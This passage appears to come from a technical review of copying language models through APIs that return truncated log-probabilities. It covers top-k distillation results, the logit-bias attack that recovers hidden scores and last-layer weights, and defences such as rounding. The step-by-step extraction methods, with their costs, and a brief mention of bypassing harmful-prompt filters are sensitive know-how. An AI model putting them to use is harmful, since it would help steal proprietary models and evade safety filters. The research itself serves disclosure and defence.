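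Where returning only labels just increases the number of queries a copier needs, the protection depends on whether the host can limit queries or make them expensive. Atli and colleagues point out that limiting how fast customers can send queries, or charging in advance for more than 100,000, also makes the service less useful to honest customers. A copier can also split the queries among many accounts. Krishna and colleagues estimated that their 67,349 queries to the sentiment classifier would cost $62.35.

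## How much does truncation cost a language-model student?

Most of the classifiers described so far had between two and a thousand classes, whereas a language model's top-20 list can leave out more than 100,000 tokens. A language-model student also has to get many predictions right in a row to write a useful answer. Truncation may therefore make the student worse at predicting text, and the student may also acquire less of the teacher's ability.

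### Students trained from scratch

Anshumann and colleagues, at Samsung Research, wanted to store a teacher's scores once and reuse them to train students of several sizes. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the full scores for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes, so they tested how few scores were enough to train a student. They used a 3-billion-parameter teacher and trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text. At each position, the students learned to match the teacher's top k probabilities, and zero for every other token.

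Each student's loss was its cross-entropy on the actual next token, averaged over the text. A student trained on the text without a teacher reached 2.81 nats, and one trained on the teacher's full distribution reached 2.75. The losses of the students trained on truncated distributions were as follows:

| k | Top-k scores, zeros elsewhere | Top-k scores, leftover probability on the actual next token |
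|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 |

When the student received only the teacher's top 20 scores or fewer, with the rest set to zero, it did worse than a student trained on text alone. It needed about 50 scores to do better, and with 300 its loss was still 0.01 higher than that of the student given the full distribution.

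The last column gives results for a simple remedy, in which the copier adds the hidden tail mass to the target for the token that came next in the training text. In the five-class example with k = 2, if the correct answer is C, the targets become 0.693 for A, 0.255 for B and 0.052 for C. At k = 20, the usual maximum for APIs, this remedy gave the student 73% of the gain from the full distribution. A copier can use it with any public text, as long as the API returns log-probabilities.

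Truncation also made the students overconfident, as expected from the gradients of the truncated loss. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 10.6% at k = 3 and 2.2% at k = 50, compared with 0.7% for the full distribution. When the leftover probability was given to the actual next token, the error was still 2.3% at k = 20. Grouping the whole tail into a single bucket reduced the error to 0.4% at k = 50, but the loss was slightly worse, at 2.77 compared with 2.76 for the first remedy. Anshumann and colleagues conclude that the student also needs some information about individual tokens in the tail.

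*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a larger drop in student performance for a similar k. Its students had between 198 million and 1.82 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Training them on the renormalised top 128 scores raised their loss by 0.11 nats. But when the actual next tokens supplied 30% of the training signal, the loss was within 0.01 nats of the result with full scores. The paper also reports on students trained on only the teacher's top token at each position. Their confidence matched how often they guessed that token, but they were overconfident about real text, which is less predictable than the teacher's top tokens.

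### Why sampled tokens work better

At any single position, keeping the top k tokens approximates the teacher's distribution at least as well as keeping any other k tokens. Anshumann and colleagues prove that the error after renormalising depends only on the probability left out, which is smallest for the top k.

Top-k truncation produces the same error each time a given context appears, so repeating the context doesn't average the error out. The loss gradient subtracts the target, so the average gradient depends on the average target. Targets that vary at random give correct gradients on average if they average out to the teacher's distribution.

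In the five-class example with k = 1, the top-1 target always gives A a probability of 1, which is a total variation distance of 0.307 from the teacher's distribution. If the developer instead draws one class at random from the teacher's distribution and uses that as the target, the distance is larger on average, at 0.453. But over many draws, the classes appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns the full distribution.

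Anshumann and colleagues drew 50 tokens per position from the teacher's full distribution and used each token's share of the draws as its target. They found that storing about 12 different tokens per position was enough. They also compared the student's gradient under each method with its gradient under the full distribution. The angle between the two was 4 degrees with 12 sampled tokens, 58 degrees with the top 12 tokens, and 30 degrees with the top 300.

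The 300-million-parameter student reached a loss of 2.75 with 12 sampled tokens, the same as with the full distribution. Even an average of 2.4 sampled tokens gave a loss of 2.77, as good as with the top 100 scores. A further experiment used 3-billion-parameter students trained on 100 billion tokens, with Llama-3-8B as the teacher.

| Training signal | Loss | Calibration error | Average task score | Judge's rating of answers |
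|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 62.2 |

The task score averages accuracy on standard language-understanding tests. For the last column, the researchers trained the students to follow instructions and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, rate their answers. Both top-k students predicted text worse than the student without a teacher but scored higher on the tasks, so loss alone overstates how much truncation harmed them. The ratings are harder to interpret, because the student trained on sampled tokens scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained on the full distribution, although sampled tokens contain less information. Noise in the targets may help a student, as the researchers suggest for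 a similar result with smaller models, or the ratings may be noisy.

The teacher's scores matter less when the student has plenty of text. After 100 billion tokens, ten times as many as before, the 300-million-parameter students all reached a loss of 2.48, whether they had learned from text alone, sampled tokens or the full distribution. The two students trained with a teacher still scored 1.2 points higher on the tasks.

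This remedy needs only random draws from the teacher, not scores. If an API samples from the whole distribution at a temperature of 1, a copier could request 50 next tokens for the same context and build the same target. But doing this for 10 billion positions would take 500 billion draws, so the method suits a developer much better than a copier.

### How much of a skill a copier recovers

A copier usually wants a particular ability that the teacher has and public models lack. Nie and colleagues created such a case with Qwen3-0.6B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. The public model solved 4.0% of the test problems. They fine-tuned it on 7,473 worked solutions, and the resulting teacher solved 44.6%. The student started from the same public model. They measured how much of the 40.6-point improvement it recovered:

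recovery = (student's accuracy − public model's accuracy) / (teacher's accuracy − public model's accuracy)

A student that solved 24.3% of the problems would therefore have recovered half of the added skill. The main comparison used GSM8K questions and gave students three kinds of access to the teacher. One student learned from the teacher's renormalised top-k scores on the questions, and another from all 151,936 logits. Neither saw any of the teacher's answers. A third student trained on 2,000 worked answers the teacher had generated.

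Nie and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's scores for encyclopaedia text. They ran every method with three random seeds and tested each student on 500 problems. The table gives the averages and each student's KL divergence from the teacher on encyclopaedia text.

| Training signal | Training text | KL divergence (nats) | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | Encyclopaedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
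| Top-k, sparse KL loss | Encyclopaedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-k, score differences and ranking | Encyclopaedia | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| All logits | Encyclopaedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k, renormalised | GSM8K questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All logits | GSM8K questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Generated answers | GSM8K questions | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |

With the same questions, truncation reduced recovery from 56.5% to 11.8%. Differences between seeds can't explain a gap that large, because the three top-k students solved 9.4%, 9.8% and 7.2% of the problems, while the three full-logit students solved 27.4%, 27.4% and 26.0%. The top-k students may have learned almost nothing from the teacher's scores on the questions, since they solved only about seven more problems in 500 than students trained on encyclopaedia text without a teacher.

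Logits on the questions alone probably taught the student to answer them because the teacher and student started with identical parameters. To match every logit, the student may have had to make many of the same internal changes that fine-tuning had made to the teacher, including some that the teacher used only when writing answers. A copier that starts from a different model wouldn't have this advantage, so Nie and colleagues say that their setting probably gives an upper bound on what such a copier could extract from scores on prompts alone.

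A student can recover more than 11.8% from top-k scores. One trained with the sparse KL loss on encyclopaedia text recovered 27.8%, even though the text was unrelated to the mathematics problems. It also did better than the student trained on every logit for the same text. The paper gives no result for a student trained with that loss on the GSM8K questions, so the best result a copier could get from truncated scores on relevant prompts is unknown.

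Truncation made no measurable difference in a second test, on programming. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, which raised its success rate from 2% to 29%. Students recovered 46.3% of the improvement from the top 20 scores, 44.4% from all logits and 100% from generated answers. The first two figures differ by about one problem in the 200-problem test, and recovery varied by 5 to 8 points between seeds. Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning has to be learned from worked answers, whereas the scores on prompts reveal more of the programming skill, but two tasks are too few to test that idea.

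The results also changed when the student was smaller than the teacher. With a Qwen3 teacher of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion, no top-k method beat training on text alone. The sparse KL loss left the student 1.454 nats from the teacher, compared with 0.559 for text alone. It also lost its advantage on top tokens, since with every training signal the student agreed with the teacher's top token about 68% of the time. The experiment measured only the match to the teacher's distribution, so it doesn't show how much skill a smaller student would recover.

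### Matching the distribution without acquiring the skill

The top-k student trained on GSM8K questions was only 0.016 nats from its teacher, yet it solved 8.8% of the problems, compared with the teacher's 44.6%. This is partly because Nie and colleagues measured the distance on encyclopaedia text, where two models can agree closely while differing on arithmetic. The student trained on generated answers was much further from the teacher, at 0.48 nats, but it had learned the mathematics.

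Even on relevant text, an average over all tokens can hide large differences on the few that matter. Suppose a worked answer has 100 tokens, five of which decide whether it is correct. At each of those five, the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, and both put the remaining probability on the same wrong token. The two models give identical probabilities at the other 95. Their average KL divergence is only 0.018 nats per token, but if both models sample their answers, the teacher gets all five right 59% of the time and the student 3% of the time.

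When a student answers a question, it also has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, whereas ordinary distillation trains it to predict the next token of text that someone else wrote. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, describe how errors then build up along the answer because the student reaches contexts it never saw in training. Scores on questions give the student no practice at writing a solution.

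The reverse can also happen, because a student doesn't need the teacher's whole distribution to give the teacher's answers. Nie and colleagues tested their models by always taking the most probable token, so a badly distorted tail did no harm as long as the top token was right. As with the Llama students, the sparse KL loss preserved the top token better than the loss on score differences and ranking, with 81.0% agreement against 75.9% in a separate comparison at k = 20. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is why the student trained with sparse KL gained more skill while moving further from the teacher's distribution.

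### Students that learn from their own writing

On-policy distillation addresses the build-up of errors by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher scores this text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. An attacker could try this by sending the student's partial answers to the API, although that might take one query per token.

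Truncation can do much more damage here. Huang and Wei trained students on mathematics problems using the teacher's top 16 tokens, renormalising both models' probabilities over that list and minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, the probability the student gave to tokens outside the list rose to about 0.6 during training. As the student wrote more of these tokens, it reached contexts in which the teacher was uncertain too.

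The renormalised loss has no gradient on the hidden tokens' logits, so it doesn't directly lower their total probability. Training on it can even raise that total. Suppose a student gives token A a probability of 0.1, token B 0.8 and the hidden tail 0.1, but the teacher prefers A. If a training step raises A's logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by the same amount, A gains less weight than B loses before normalisation. After softmax, the tail has grown from 0.10 to 0.13, although its logits haven't changed.

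Leaving out renormalisation makes matters worse with reverse KL. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that the loss is then lowest when the student gives each listed token only 1/e of the teacher's probability. In the five-class example with k = 2, the student would give A 0.255, B 0.094 and the tail 0.651. With the usual loss, the same omission means the loss is lowest when the student gives the tail zero probability.

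Huang and Wei solved the problem by adding one token to represent the whole tail, like the bucket in ordinary distillation. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The first method uses a single score per position, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student generated.

| Teacher and student | Score of the written token | Top 16, renormalised | Top 16 and a tail token |
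|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.2% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

The students learned less from sixteen scores with the wrong loss than from a single score. The wrong loss also hurt accuracy outside mathematics. On a multiple-choice science test, the first pair's student scored 23% with renormalised scores and 76% with the tail token. With the tail token, the number of scores made little difference. For another pair of Qwen3 models, average accuracy was 30.4% with k = 2 and 30.9% with k = 32. An API that returns log-probabilities for a few tokens therefore gives an on-policy copier most of what it needs, if the copier can afford the queries.

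Khanbayov and Kurban found that truncation did most of its harm at positions where the teacher's next-token predictions were uncertain. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on text it had generated itself, using the renormalised top 100 scores from Qwen3-8B and the usual direction of KL divergence. The student's distance from the teacher was 0.45 nats at the half of positions where the teacher's predictions were more certain, compared with 0.42 with full scores, and 4.03 nats at the other half, compared with 0.59.

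### Is top-k good enough in ordinary practice?

Truncation usually does little harm to the student when a developer distils on existing text and can keep 100 or more scores. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, stored the top 100 scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a 3.2-billion-parameter student on them. The training loss was almost identical to that of a run with the full distribution, and each step took 29% less time because the teacher no longer had to run alongside the student. This evidence is limited because the comparison covers only training loss and the profiling runs lasted 15 steps. The student was also a compressed version of the teacher, so it had less to learn than an outside copier's student would.

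Khanbayov and Kurban made a fuller comparison, with six random seeds for each pair of models. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, on held-out text, so lower values are better.

| Teacher and student | Full distribution | Top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B | 18.62 | 18.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | 13.89 | 13.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-1B | 14.28 | 15.42 |
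| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | 11.68 | 11.72 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, SmolLM2-360M | 12.56 | 12.57 |

Truncation slightly helped both Qwen3 students and clearly hurt only the Gemma student. The Gemma teacher also had the most hidden probability, with a median of 1.2% outside the top 1,024 tokens, compared with about 0.05% for the Qwen3 teachers. Five teacher-student pairs are too few to show that this caused the harm. With k = 256, a student of Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 12.15, about 4% above the 11.66 it reached with full scores.

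The choice of teacher and student mattered more than k. At k = 64, the student's distance from the teacher ranged from 0.430 to 0.825 nats across three Qwen3 pairs, and raising k to 1,024 for the worst pair reduced the distance only to 0.731. Differences between teacher-student pairs may be one reason why published studies disagree about whether truncation does harm. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to predict the effect of truncation from how consistently a teacher ranks its tail tokens, but the prediction failed.

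Developers who keep fewer scores often use a loss designed for truncated outputs. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses the top 20 scores and groups all other tokens into a single bucket, without renormalising. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on Liquid AI's family of small language models, describes a loss with one part that compares the total probability the teacher and student give to the top-k tokens, and another that compares how they divide that probability among those tokens.

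The LFM2 loss applies temperature only to the second part, which avoids the large errors that occur at high temperatures when hidden tokens are assigned zero probability. With those zeros, the KL divergence between teacher and student approaches log(V/k) as the temperature rises, or about 8.9 nats when 20 of 152,000 tokens are visible. Language-model developers can usually avoid the problem by using a temperature of 1, which *Distillation Scaling Laws* found gave the best students at every size tested.

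A copier limited to 20 log-probabilities is worse off than these developers, but can still get much of the benefit on ordinary text by combining those log-probabilities with the actual next tokens. In the experiments with 300-million-parameter students, the limit would raise the student's loss by about 0.01 or 0.02 nats. Truncation is riskier when a single improbable token decides the outcome. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work by Shen, Chen and Mao on models that call external tools, in which top-k lists held 99.99% of the probability but still left out tokens critical to the decision.

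## Can the hidden scores be recovered through the API?

A single top-k response leaves much of the tail undetermined, but a copier can resend the prompt with different settings. Until early 2024, customers of OpenAI and Google could uncover every hidden score by using a common setting called the logit bias. This is a number that the customer chooses and the API adds to a token's logit before softmax. Developers use it to block unwanted words or steer the text.

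### Raising a hidden token into view

Carlini and colleagues used the bias to lift hidden tokens into the top k. Suppose the API in the five-class example returns the top two log-probabilities, and the copier adds 10 to C's logit. C now has a logit of 12, above A's 5, so the API returns C at −0.001 and A at −7.001. C is 7 ahead of A, and the copier subtracts the bias of 10 to find that C's original logit is 3 below A's, which matches the original logits of 2 and 5.

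For a hidden token i, a reference token R and a bias of B, the calculation is

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where z is a logit and y is a log-probability returned by the API. The copier needs the reference token because the bias also increases the sum in softmax, which lowers every log-probability by the same amount. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that shift.

Two more queries, one with the bias on D and one with the bias on E, show that their logits are 4 and 5 below A's. The copier now has all the differences between logits, and softmax turns them into the full distribution. The reference token always takes one place on the list, so each query reveals k − 1 new values. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 20, recovering every score takes about 5,300 queries per prompt.

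In theory, a copier can read k values per query without the reference token by solving for the softmax sum. But the biased tokens take nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, so small rounding errors cause large errors in the result. Carlini and colleagues found that this method was less precise and took more queries in practice.

A much stricter API would still leak scores. Suppose it returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering C's logit by 1 makes A slightly more probable, and A's log-probability rises from −0.3665 to −0.3445. The size of this change gives C's original probability:

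p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

Here y and y′ are A's log-probabilities before and after the bias, and p comes to about 0.034, close to the true 0.035. The method is less precise because an improbable token barely affects the top token's probability.

### What full score lists reveal about the last layer

A language model calculates its logits from a hidden state, a list of h numbers that represents the text so far. The last layer has h weights for each token in the vocabulary. To calculate a token's logit, it multiplies each of that token's weights by the corresponding number in the hidden state and adds up the results. h is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model can therefore produce only lists of logits that lie in an h-dimensional subspace of all possible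 lists.

Suppose h is 2 in the five-class example, and the weights are (2, 1) for A, (1, 2) for B, (0, 2) for C, (1, −1) for D and (1, −2) for E. The hidden state (2, 1) then gives the usual logits of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The table adds two inputs, with hidden states (1, 3) and (3, 2), and lists each logit as a difference from A's.

| Input | B − A | C − A | D − A | E − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
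| Second | 2 | 1 | −7 | −10 |
| Third | −1 | −4 | −7 | −9 |

A copier who has these numbers but not the weights can work out that the third row is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. The table has a matrix rank of 2, meaning that two rows are enough to build the rest. More inputs would add rows without raising the matrix rank, so the copier learns that h is 2. For a real model, the copier needs slightly more than h prompts, and the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each.

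Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. The copier instead calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and estimated h to within 1 of the true value for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the variation in the other 11 directions was too small to detect at the model's precision.

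The same calculation gives the last layer's weights up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix, a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs alone.

### What the attack recovered and what it cost

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimension of five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five figures but asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers extracted the last layer of only two models and estimated the cost of doing so for the rest.

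| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They kept the cost down by biasing one token so strongly that the model generated it repeatedly. Each repetition in effect gave the model a new, slightly longer prompt. A smaller bias on four other tokens kept them on the list, so one request returned four useful values for each of many prompts.

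The attack can't go beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers aren't linear. A copier therefore gains only a small part of the model and a clue to its overall size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and tried to estimate the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that h was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more, so the estimate is rough at best.

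### Filling in the rest of the scores

Once a copier knows the subspace, most of the bias queries are unnecessary. Suppose the copier has the first two rows of the table above and measures only B and C for the third input, getting −1 and −4. The only combination of the two rows that fits these values is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. That combination gives −7 for D and −9 for E, so the copier doesn't need to query either.

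For a real model, about h measured scores determine the whole list of scores, where h is the model's hidden dimension. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, h = 4,096 and k = 20, recovering the list for a new prompt takes about 216 queries instead of about 5,300.

The copier first has to find the subspace, which takes full scores for 4,096 prompts, or about 22 million queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost $512 for a gpt-3.5-like model with k = 5. The estimate rose to $2,724 when they accounted for OpenAI's API returning slightly different scores for identical queries, possibly because it ran on different hardware. To tell these sets of scores apart, they left the top two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between their scores as an identifier.

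Even with the shortcut, collecting full scores for a million positions to train a student would take about 237 million queries, compared with 5.3 billion without it and one million for plain top-20 lists. The students trained by Anshumann and colleagues got most of the benefit of full scores from 20 log-probabilities and the actual next tokens. Recovering the hidden scores therefore makes more sense for someone copying the model who wants parameters, or who needs exact scores for a few important prompts.

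Customers can also use the subspace to check which model they are getting. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small open model lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor could use the same test to detect an unannounced update.

### How OpenAI and Google changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how customers could combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to the attack.

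OpenAI's API still applied the bias when generating text, but the bias no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Some customers discovered this when their programs stopped working. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer described setting the bias to 100 for certain tokens so that the API would return their scores. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer noted that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of 5.

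The longer list didn't undo the protection. When the bias doesn't affect the scores, repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens, so the copier gets only 19 differences per prompt. Using more prompts doesn't help to find the subspace either, because each one adds 4,096 unknowns in the hidden state but only 19 equations, and almost any last layer of that size could satisfy the equations. Separating the bias from the scores therefore protected the last layer more than a smaller k would have.

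However, a copier can still use a bias that affects only the text. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the highest-scoring token. In the five-class example, the copier can raise C's bias until the answer changes from A to C, which happens at 3, the gap between their logits. The copier can find that point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. A faster version biases many tokens at once, so each answer shows which one has the highest score after the biases are added. Carlini and colleagues compared the methods, measuring precision as the number of binary digits that matched the true logit.

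| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 log-probabilities, affected by bias | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top 5 log-probabilities, affected by bias | No reference token | 0.64 | 11.5 bits |
| Top log-probability, affected by bias | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Text only, affected by bias | Search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 bits |
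| Text only, affected by bias | Search, many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

By these figures, separating the bias from the scores makes the attack about 15 times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. The search can't be made much faster, because OpenAI allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens per query, and an answer that names one of 300 tokens carries only about 8 bits. With a known subspace and h = 4,096, a new prompt would take about 15,000 queries. Finlayson and colleagues considered attacks on this scale feasible, since one person could find the subspace and publish it for everyone else to use until the host changed the last layer.

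Removing the logit bias closes both routes. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full outputs without it, but noted that honest customers would lose a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggested offering a list of blocked tokens instead. A block list would also leak hidden scores if blocking a token changed the returned scores. In the example, blocking B would bring C into the top two next to A, and blocking both B and C would bring in D. To prevent this, the host has to calculate the returned scores before applying the customer's settings, or keep the block list short.

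An API can also leak hidden scores if it returns the log-probability of each token the model writes, even when that token is outside the top k. A copier can then use logit bias to force a hidden token into the text and read its score. Until 2023, OpenAI returned scores for the tokens in a customer's prompt, so a copier could get a hidden token's score by typing the token.

### What remains visible without a bias

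A top-20 list can still reveal a model's number format. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked it out from a single API call. Converting logits to log-probabilities with softmax shifts them all by the same amount, so they searched for a shift that turned the 20 log-probabilities back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

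Returning only the order of the tokens, without their scores, doesn't fully protect the last layer if the list is long enough. A small hidden dimension limits which token orders a model can produce, just as it limits the logits. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a random last layer with seven tokens and h = 3, which can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. They recovered an approximate last layer from complete orderings of the vocabulary, although researchers had generally assumed that such attacks needed log-probabilities. Restricting the list to a small enough k prevented the attack.

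They also suggest that a host could use longer lists to identify its model, because few other models could produce the same order. In one test, distinguishing the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its instruction-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens, far more than a list of 20 provides.

A copier who gets only text can estimate the hidden probabilities from repeated samples, but rare tokens require many samples. For a token with probability p, the relative standard error after n samples is about 1/√(np). A token with a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples for a standard error of 10%, or about 0.1 in its logit. If the tail follows the pattern that Narashiman and colleagues measured, the 1,000th most probable token has a probability of about 0.000012 and requires about 8 million samples for the same precision. The copier would have to repeat this sampling for every prompt.

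Raising the temperature makes rare tokens appear more often. In the five-class example, E appears in about 0.5% of samples at T = 1 and 4% at T = 2. At T = 2, the copier has to double the measured log-ratios, which also doubles their error. Even so, estimating E's logit to within about 0.1 takes about 10,000 samples at T = 2, compared with 21,000 at T = 1. Changing the temperature doesn't help with tokens that the host removes by top-k sampling.

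Sampling is therefore a poor way to recover the scores for a particular prompt, even though sampled tokens work well as training targets.

### Attacks that assume more access

Some recent papers describe more ambitious ways to copy a model from its logits, but they assume access that a top-20 API doesn't provide. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the matrix of scores from single tokens to whole continuations. Each row is still a prompt, but each column is a continuation followed by a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the prompt and the continuation. The last layer alone doesn't force this larger matrix to have a low rank, but they found that low-rank matrices approximated it well in a wide range of models.

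A prompt's row is therefore roughly a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. The researchers continued a target prompt by combining the logits that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model gave for nonsensical, unrelated prompts. The text was coherent, and its distribution was closer to the model's own than that of some earlier training checkpoints. They note that this method could bypass filters that block harmful prompts.

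In their main experiments, they recorded logits for only 50 tokens per continuation, the ones most likely to follow it on its own, and did so after every prompt. Many of these tokens could fall outside the top 20 once a different prompt came first, so a copier would need to read the scores of chosen tokens, as the logit bias allowed before 2024.

The learning guarantee that Golowich and colleagues published two months later needs even more information, because it relies on full lists of scores. If the API returned 20 scores and the bias still affected them, recovering each list would take about 5,300 queries. The number of lists their method needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

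Samples can't replace these scores. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 in one model and 40 and 20 in another. The less likely token has a probability of at most about two in a billion, so a million samples from each model would almost certainly look identical. But combining logits from several prompts can shrink them, which makes the difference visible. If the combination divides them by 40, the less likely token has a probability of 0.269 in the first model and 0.378 in the second.

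The guarantee doesn't yet cover real models, even with full access, because it requires the error of the low-rank approximation to fall as a high power of the matrix rank. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the error fell only as the 0.1 power, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the method, tested on a very small model trained on children's stories (TinyStories-8M), produced readable text with mistakes such as "One day was a little girl".

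*Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) combines Carlini and colleagues' attack with distillation. The researchers recovered the last layer of distilGPT-2, an 81-million-parameter model, from fewer than 10,000 queries. They then kept that layer fixed in a student model and trained the rest of the student on the teacher's softened scores and public text.

Their low query count depends on the API returning at least h + 1 unrounded logits per query. DistilGPT-2 has a hidden dimension of 768, so the API would have to return at least 769. With top-20 scores and a working logit bias, collecting the scores of every token in the vocabulary for 769 prompts would take about 2 million queries. They justify the assumption by citing Carlini and colleagues' success with commercial APIs, but that success depended on combining logit bias with returned scores, which OpenAI and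 Google have since restricted.

The quality of the copy is also doubtful. Gharami and colleagues report that a six-layer student reproduced 97.6% of the teacher's "hidden-state geometry", based on the cosine similarity between the two models' internal representations. But the student's perplexity was 1,959 and the teacher's was 1,826, while the small models in Khanbayov and Kurban's tests had perplexities between 12 and 19 on other text. Even the teacher was therefore predicting very badly, perhaps because of an error in the evaluation. The KL divergence between student and teacher was 15.66, which, if measured in nats per token, is about ten times the worst result in Nie and colleagues' distillation tests.

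## How does truncation compare with rounding, noise and altered scores?

Truncation leaves the scores it returns unchanged. A host can instead return every score but round it, add random noise, or alter it so that a student model learns the wrong thing. These methods differ from truncation in how much information they remove, whether the top label stays correct, what honest users lose, and whether a copier who knows the defence can undo it.

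### Rounding

Rounded to one decimal place, the probabilities in the five-class example are 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. C, D and E disappear, as they do under top-2 truncation, but rounding also makes the comparison between A and B less exact. Their logits differ by 1, but the copier can tell only that the difference is between 0.62 and 1.10. Rounding can also hide which label is top, since 0.34 and 0.26 both become 0.3.

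Rounding log-probabilities removes much less information than truncation. To one decimal place, the five log-probabilities in the example become −0.4, −1.4, −3.4, −4.4 and −5.4, which puts every probability, including E's, within about 5% of its true value. Adding rounding to truncation would make the defence slightly stronger, because the copier would no longer know the hidden tail mass exactly. From −0.4 and −1.4 alone, the copier could work out only that it lies between 0.036 and 0.128.

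Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested rounding on image classifiers in *ModelGuard*. They sent each classifier 50,000 photographs from other collections and trained a copy with the same architecture on its answers. For a classifier of 256 kinds of object, the copy reached 83.00% accuracy from full scores and 79.53% from probabilities rounded to one decimal place, which is 96% of the accuracy from full scores. Top-5 truncation also left a copy with 96% of its accuracy in *Knockoff Nets*, though with a different classifier and training method.

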